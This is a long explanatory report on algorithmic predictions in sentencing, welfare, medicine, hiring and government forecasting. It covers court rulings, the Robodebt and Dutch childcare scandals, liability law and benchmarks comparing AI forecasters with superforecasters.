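In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he had pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The judge referred to his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. He also argued that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they were based partly on his sex.

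In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts about him that went into his COMPAS scores, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

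This limit is hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use scores when deciding whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community. For many offenders the alternative is prison, so a score that influences the decision about supervision also influences whether they are imprisoned. Requiring judges to give independent reasons does not solve the problem, because a judge who has seen a high score can sincerely cite a long criminal record to justify a six-year sentence, even if the same record would have led to four years without the score.

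The court also required a written warning in any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores. The warning must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores compare the defendant with a national sample, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate minority offenders too high. It must also say that the tool must be checked regularly as populations change and was not designed for sentencing. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that the warning would work, since a judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know how much to discount it.

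No published study appears to have tested whether the Wisconsin court's warnings changed any sentences. The closest evidence is discouraging, because general warnings about automation have had mixed effects in experiments and judges vary greatly in how they use scores. Researchers could test the court's warning by giving judges the same hypothetical case files with no warning, the court's warning, or the local reoffending rate for people with that score.

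Other states have tried to make scores easier to challenge. In 2017 a Kansas appeals court ruled that a judge should have let the defendant John Walls see the full risk assessment used to set his probation conditions. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars companies from claiming trade secrets. Since 2021 California has required its pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years. These rules are closer to the banks' approach because they let someone examine the model.

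### Recent guidance for judges

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines on AI in courts in December 2025. They recommend that courts assess systems before adopting them and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. The senior judges of England and Wales updated their guidance in October 2025, mainly to deal with forged evidence and chatbots that invent cases. Neither document gives a defendant a way to overturn a sentence because the judge relied too heavily on a model's score.

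In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a draft of a binding rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. An expert who gives an opinion in court must show that the opinion rests on enough data and on reliable methods, properly applied. A party can avoid this requirement by submitting a program's output without an expert. Under the draft rule, such output would have to meet the same standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027.

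Even if the courts adopt Rule 707, it would do little about risk scores, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, where judges see most of these scores. A company in a patent dispute might therefore have to prove that its software is reliable, while prosecutors could use an untested score to argue that someone should stay in jail.

### What each profession could borrow

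The rules leave different people able to check, overrule and challenge a prediction.

| | Banks | Hospitals | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who validates the model** | Independent staff, whose work regulators can examine | The FDA for regulated devices; otherwise the hospital, if it chooses | Often the developer or a state agency; some states require regular checks |
| **Who may override it** | Loan officers, if the bank allows it | The treating doctor | The judge |
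| **Who sees the outcomes** | The bank, for loans it made | The hospital, though treatment changes the outcome | State agencies, for people who were released; judges seldom get a summary |
| **Who can contest the result** | Applicants get reasons but no right to a new decision | Patients may not know a model was used; insured patients can appeal a refusal to pay | Defendants can argue against the score and appeal, but may not see how it works |

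Independent validation would transfer well to courts. A state could give a small team access to court records and the power to suspend a risk tool, with no ties to the company that sells it. This need not threaten judges' independence, since the team would assess the tool and not their sentences. A single county usually has too few cases to check a tool's calibration precisely. A county that releases 300 defendants a year, 10% of whom commit a new crime, would need almost seven years to reach the 200 events that statisticians recommend for a precise calibration curve. A state with 20 such counties could reach that number in about four months, plus the time needed to follow up the last defendants, though it might miss a problem in one county.

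Hospitals could adopt the banks' validation arrangement for models that the FDA does not review. The validators would need to report to someone other than the department that bought the model, and smaller hospitals could share a team. Comparing predictions with outcomes, as banks do, requires more care in medicine because doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted.

Override records could help banks, hospitals and courts, but US bank regulators unfortunately dropped them from their guidance just as more staff began to work with AI. In hospitals and courts, the records would be most useful if an independent team studied them hundreds at a time, because a judge who expected criticism for each departure from a score might stop departing from it, even when a defendant had a good explanation.

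The duty to give reasons could extend to any decision that uses a score with identifiable factors, including a refusal of bail or benefits. Giving reasons takes little work once software can produce them automatically, and it lets affected people supply facts that only they know. A defendant who reads "two missed court dates" can point out that he was in hospital for one of them. The duty works less well with language models until developers can show that the stated reasons are the ones that actually produced the prediction.

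California's rule for insurers would suit benefits agencies. Software could approve claims, but only a caseworker could refuse one. If the software approves 920 of 1,000 claims, an agency that used to spend one minute reviewing each claim can spend 12.5 minutes on each of the remaining 80 without hiring anyone. It would still need to recheck a random sample of the approvals to find claims it should not have paid. The rule is harder to apply to bail, where a wrong release can lead to someone being injured and a wrong detention can make an innocent person lose a job, so it is not obvious which decision to automate.

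Medicine's reliance on the professional's judgement is harder to copy, because a doctor can examine the patient, order another test and often see within days whether the treatment worked. A recruiter or caseworker with only a score and a file can't do these things. The Wisconsin warning is the easiest measure to copy and probably the least useful in its present form. If a statewide team validated the scores, a court could replace the warning with a figure, such as how many of every 100 local defendants with the same score were arrested again within two years.

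## Who is responsible when a decision follows a wrong prediction?

Suppose an AI system marks a shadow on a chest X-ray as possible cancer. The radiologist takes the shadow for an old scar and clears the patient, who comes back a year later with a tumour that has spread. The patient may want to know who was to blame, who will pay for the harm, and who will explain what happened.

A radiologist who follows a wrong prediction about a shadow on a scan may deserve no blame if most radiologists would have judged the shadow the same way. The patient might still receive money. Sweden, for example, compensates many avoidable medical injuries without asking patients to prove negligence. The hospital owes an explanation in any case, because it chose the software and decided how its staff would use it.

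*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an accountable person must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Accountability in this sense is separate from compensation. A hospital can pay a patient in return for silence and never explain what it did, while a public inquiry can obtain a full account even if nobody is compensated.

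### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the things learning machines do. On his account, people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator that control. If the machine works as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted.

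One example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who is told they have cancer may suffer greatly, but the designers' choice was defensible and no expert was on site to check the result.

The argument is strongest for blame. Matthias is right that knowing how often a machine works well doesn't rule out a particular error. But a drug company can't predict which patient will have a bad reaction either, and it can still estimate how many will and set money aside to compensate them. Most of the risk scores that courts and hospitals use stay fixed until someone updates them, so their developers can measure the error rate before release.

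Johnson objects that a responsibility gap would result from human choices. People would have to release a machine that nobody understands and then agree that nobody has to answer for it. They could refuse to do either. Strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not careless, already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control.

Some organisations benefit from leaving responsibility unclear. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use "agency laundering" to mean obscuring one's own responsibility by handing a task to a technology, which makes it harder for others to demand an account. For example, a manager who chose a system and set its cut-off does this by telling an applicant that "the system" rejected them.

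Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, any choice is terrible, and letting a machine choose might spare a doctor lasting guilt. This is a reason to relieve the doctor of blame, but not to deny the family of the patient who died an explanation of how the hospital set the machine's priorities.

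### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to an accident often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error had caused the accident.

The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. A relief valve had jammed open, and the plant's managers had ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks. Elish argues that blaming the operators protected the system's reputation and drew attention away from the people who designed and ran it.

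A responsibility gap is the mistake of concluding that nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control, while a crumple zone is the mistake of holding someone responsible who had too little. A benefits agency could make either mistake with the same software, depending on whether it blames the algorithm or the caseworker who had only a minute to check the result.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's earnings by simple averaging, not with a learned model. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If someone could not explain a discrepancy, which often required payslips from years before, the government divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

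Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this becomes a debt of A$4,550, although the person owes nothing. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion.

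A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that several groups could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income was not a lawful basis for the scheme's debts, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 left out this advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding.

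From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method. It did not appeal the rulings, so they stayed unpublished and other recipients could not learn of them. Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The government finally conceded a test case in court in November 2019.

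The government later agreed to refund about A$750 million and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be punished.

There is no plausible responsibility gap here. Anyone who understood the calculation could see that it would fail for people with irregular work. The officials who knew the scheme was probably unlawful had reasons to keep quiet, since it was expected to save a lot of money and the people receiving the debts had little money for a legal challenge.

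### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, the tax authority began using a learned model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the reviewing officials were not told why an application had scored highly. So they could not tell a suspicious claim from one that scored highly because of the applicant's nationality.

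Much of the damage came from how officials applied the law, not from the score alone. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could document only €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters because of small mistakes or because they used a particular childcare agency. Families would still have gone into debt if the model had been perfectly calibrated to predict who had made mistakes.

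In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, and the national ombudsman each advised the authority to compensate one group of parents, but it did not do so at the time. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), also criticised parliament, which had demanded a tough approach to fraud, and the administrative courts. The highest of these courts had accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

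The government resigned in January 2021. It offered each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, though many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

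The inquiry gave the public an account of what happened, the payments gave parents some compensation, and the resignation placed political blame on ministers. However, most of those ministers returned to office as caretakers, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later.

### When a radiologist overrides the AI

In most countries, the patient whose radiologist dismissed the shadow would have to prove negligence by showing that a competent radiologist would have acted differently and that earlier treatment would have led to a better result. The AI's correct finding gives the patient's lawyer a dated record that the system flagged the tumour, but it does not prove negligence, because the same system may also have flagged dozens of harmless scars.

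Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people react to such a record in *Randomized Study of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either lung cancer or bleeding in the brain, and judged whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
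|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were much more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI finding. A radiologist who agreed with an incorrect AI finding had little or no more protection than one who used no AI. Participants who learned how often the AI made mistakes were more lenient towards the radiologist, although this effect was clearer for the brain bleed than for the cancer.

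In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer told 2,000 US adults about a doctor who received AI advice on the dose of a cancer drug and either followed or rejected it. In every version, the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

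Both experiments suggest that doctors can reduce their legal risk by agreeing with the AI. Suppose a radiologist is inclined to dismiss AI findings in 100 patients, one of whom has cancer. Dismissing them all spares 99 people further tests but exposes the radiologist to one lawsuit they are likely to lose. Ordering tests for all 100 patients avoids that lawsuit, and patients seldom sue over an unnecessary test. The radiologist therefore has a reason to order the tests even if their total harm to patients outweighs the benefit of finding one cancer earlier.

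The evidence is limited because participants read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury, and neither experiment covered a radiologist who follows a false alarm and orders a harmful biopsy. But doctors may change their behaviour based on how they expect a jury to decide, even if their expectations are wrong. A hospital could reduce the pressure to accept the AI's findings by recording its false alarm rate and the radiologist's reason for each override, which would help a jury see why dismissing a finding was reasonable.

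### Suing the supplier

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a US supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age or disability. Other applicants have since added a claim of sex discrimination. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, so they do not have to show that Workday intended to discriminate.

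US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the argument that the software supplier Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. If suppliers couldn't be sued as agents, applicants screened by their software might have no effective claim against the company best able to correct it.

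Workday replies to the applicants suing it that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge," according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 who had joined the age-discrimination claim. It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each employer chooses whether and how to use them. The plaintiffs say the same screening logic ran for every employer, so one trial could establish whether it discriminates.

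The judge has not yet ruled on these requests, and no court has found that the tools discriminate. The hearing on the requests is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A higher court may also have to decide whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not, according to HR Dive. In July, Lin refused to let Workday take that question to an appeals court early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

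If the class fails, applicants could still sue individually, but few would. Each would need expensive experts to examine the software, and might not have got the job anyway. Many would not know that an employer had used AI, and Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggests this may be one reason there have been so few such cases.

### Suing the deployer

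In the UnitedHealth case, the same corporate group made and used the predictions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and the family paid for almost a year of care until Lokken died.

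The families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 allege that the insurer used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its latest formal reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

News reports often repeat the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals described earlier, these reversals are weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that patients didn't appeal. A denial can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

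An alleged staff target may matter more than the error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. Applied to a single patient with a 20-day prediction, that target would leave less than five hours' leeway. If the report is right, staff had a strong reason to end care even when they could see that a patient still couldn't walk, and blaming them would make them a crumple zone, held responsible for following their managers' instructions.

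In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but kept those for breach of contract and bad faith. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. To win, the families therefore need to show that a prediction replaced the review they had paid for, but not that the prediction was inaccurate.

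In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about the tool. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December for the families to ask the court to let them represent other patients. A trial is unlikely before December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult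 and the claim is likely to be true.

This could help the patient if the AI missed the tumour and the radiologist relied on its result. But one missed cancer does not prove a defect. If the system misses one cancer in ten, as the manufacturer stated, a court may find that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If the AI found the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the finding, the patient has no product claim, because the software worked.

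The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination or the refusal of a loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim for other kinds of harm. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected job applicants and borrowers must therefore rely on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's general liability rules.

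Under Colorado's new law on automated decisions, courts in state discrimination cases will divide fault between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The law does not make either one liable for the other's share. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70% responsible and the employer, as deployer, 30%. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant will probably collect only $30,000.

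The law also protects developers when a deployer uses their tool for a purpose they did not intend. This is fair to a company whose scheduling software an employer secretly uses to rank applicants, but it may encourage developers to describe their products' intended uses narrowly. A company can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discrimination. This applies both to a large developer that supplies a biased model to a small employer and to an employer that misuses a sound one.

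### Who can prevent the error?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When a prediction is wrong, who that is depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Who can find it most easily | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses one type of tumour everywhere | Developer | Testing on cases from many hospitals |
| The model overstates risk at one hospital | Deployer | Comparing predictions with local outcomes |
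| Staff have too little time to check outputs | Deployer | Looking at workloads and overrides |
| The model lacks a fact that is obvious in person | Decision-maker | Talking to the patient or applicant |

If a developer can find a fault for $500,000, while 300 hospitals would each have to spend $20,000 to find it themselves, or $6 million in total, it makes sense to hold the developer liable. It makes less sense if a hospital ignored the instructions or never checked the model on its own patients.

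Individual decision-makers are usually the worst people to hold responsible for errors they could find only by comparing many cases. They also rarely set their own workload and cannot change the model. Threatening a radiologist with a lawsuit changes none of this, and the juror experiments suggest that it may make the radiologist agree with the AI too often. Personal liability is easier to justify for someone who had the time and information to notice an obvious mistake, or who knowingly hid one, as some officials did in Robodebt.

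For most decisions, it is probably best to let the affected person claim full compensation from the deployer, which can then recover a share from the developer. The affected person often knows only who made the decision, while the deployer has the records and a contract with the developer. If the developer goes bankrupt, the loss also falls on the organisation that chose it. Small deployers would need insurance, and insurers might ask for local tests of the model first.

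If deployers were liable only for mistakes that involved AI, they might avoid useful models. A hospital might reject a system that prevents ten missed cancers and causes one, because it would be liable for the one but not for the ten it would miss without the system. The same standard should therefore apply to errors made without a model. If competent hospitals use a tool because it finds more cancers, and another hospital rejects it, a patient whose cancer that hospital misses should be able to argue that rejecting the tool was negligent.

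Compensation does little to deter governments, because they pay it with taxpayers' money, often after the responsible ministers have left. In Robodebt, the tribunal identified the error more than two years before the scheme ended. A rule that an agency must either appeal such a ruling or stop using the method on anyone would have forced the agency to choose in 2017.

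## How should policymakers use AI forecasts of world events?

Governments also act on forecasts of wars, epidemics and elections, which affect whole populations. A ministry that wanted a good forecast used to have to ask experts, look for a prediction market (where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability), or hire superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The start-up FutureSearch can produce an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

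### How a forecasting system works

The best forecasting systems run a language model many times in a fixed procedure. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research a question separately. Each chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again and gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for points where the others disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and then gives a combined forecast. A system from the company Cassi AI also breaks the question into smaller ones.

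A single forecast is not enough, because the same model can give very different answers to the same question. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, one model forecast each question eight times, and on 38% of the questions its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of repeated forecasts was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final probability, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The model did better when they asked it to check disputed facts.

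The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. One remedy is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a 70% forecast (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 49 to 9, or 84%. But the same correction turns a 5% chance into 0.3%, so a setting that improves ordinary forecasts could lead a ministry to dismiss the risk of a rare disaster.

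The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. The system estimated a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

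### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) poses 500 yes-or-no questions in its ForecastBench benchmark. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties in four months. Market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event.

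In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that chance could explain the remaining differences, but it doesn't show that there are none. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

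The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them, FRI adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, while the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered. This comparison understates Cassi's skill if markets have become harder to beat since 2024, and overstates it if they have become easier.

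Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to research in databases. Both objections limit what the result can show. But the AI systems also make only one forecast for each market question, and few ministries have a team of superforecasters to use instead.

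FRI planned a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It appears not to have published any results by early December.

Another objection is that AI systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench shows to many of them. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due and found that 442 did significantly worse. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts, which makes the test somewhat harsh. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, came closest to beating the market, along with Cassi.

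Whether a model is copying market prices matters to a ministry because most of its questions have no market price. FRI's own basic models, which have no access to news, scored 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without them, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Systems that search the news can improve on the market price when combined with it. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater found that their system alone did slightly worse than the price, but the combination beat the price. These were mostly past questions, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests can accidentally reveal the outcome to the model, although Alur's team checked for this. A ministry should ask suppliers for results on new questions that have no market price.

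In February, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to people and machines. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters, and the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

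Together, these results make it reasonable to treat the best systems as roughly equal to top human forecasters on yes-or-no questions that resolve within months. A ministry does not need to know which is slightly more accurate, because its usual alternative is advice from officials and experts whose accuracy nobody has measured.

### Rare and distant events

A good average Brier score is weak evidence that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 3% adds 0.0004, less than a tenth of the gap between Cassi's score and the superforecasters'. But if a ministry would act once the probability reached 2%, that error would change its decision.

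Yes-or-no questions can hide errors about how bad an event will be. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave models data from the early weeks of 1,339 US measles seasons and asked for a range of possible later case numbers. More capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. The more capable models projected that rapid growth would continue and set the top of the range too high for most seasons. Scoring the forecasts against a single threshold did not reveal this problem.

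The same pattern appeared with COVID-19, but it reversed when the models were given the country and start date. The models in this test had little more than a series of numbers, so a system that reads the news might do better. Still, the size of a stockpile depends on the upper end of the forecast range, and a high score on yes-or-no questions cannot establish that a system predicts that upper end accurately.

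Evidence on how accurately people forecast distant events is even scarcer. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many old forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to score. Forecasters can also repeat a mistake for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI soon solved one. That miss alone could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a fault in the method.

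### What happens if the government acts?

The question "How many people will die if schools close?" can refer to either a conditional forecast, which describes the situations in which schools do close, or an interventional forecast, which describes what closing them would cause. Policymakers can reach opposite decisions depending on which forecast they use.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe epidemic. The government would close schools in 90% of severe epidemics and 5% of mild ones. In a severe epidemic, the chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 80% with schools open and 50% with them closed. In a mild one it is zero.

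| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 41% | 2% |
| Interventional forecast | 10% | 16% |

Closing schools lowers the risk, but the conditional forecasts show a much higher risk when schools close, because schools mostly close when the epidemic is already severe. The forecasts of risk given that schools close and the forecasts of the effect of closing them are both accurate, but they answer different questions. An official who uses the first kind to decide whether to close schools can be misled even if the forecaster is perfect.

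Forecasts of what an intervention would do are hard to test because only one version of history happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test them in a computer strategy game. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions. They report that all nine models forecast slightly better on average when told about the change, but they present these early trials as demonstrations. Skill at forecasting a game may also not transfer to public policy.

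Even ordinary conditional forecasts remain unproven. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI found in an earlier test that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and the experts it spoke to thought that top superforecasters were still better. A new benchmark is in preparation. Some suppliers already sell answers to these questions and to questions about conditions the customer controls. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate tool for the second kind. That distinction is right, but it doesn't show that the tool's answers are accurate.

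A published warning of a mask shortage may cause one by leading people to buy masks. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts whose accuracy depends on how people respond to them. A ministry could ask for the chance of a shortage with and without a limit on purchases. It could also delay publishing the forecast until it has ordered its own masks, though this would be less open.

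### Shared errors

Asking three AI systems is less useful than it sounds if they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If *n* equally accurate and unbiased forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the expected squared error by

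[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

Averaging forecasts from three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the squared error, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. Some correlation is unavoidable, since even well-reasoned forecasts are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so 0.77 overstates how far the models share faults in reasoning.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but removing it hurt the combination most because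 its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

Traditional epidemic models have the same weakness. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut error by 34% compared with a simple baseline, while the best single model cut it by 33%.

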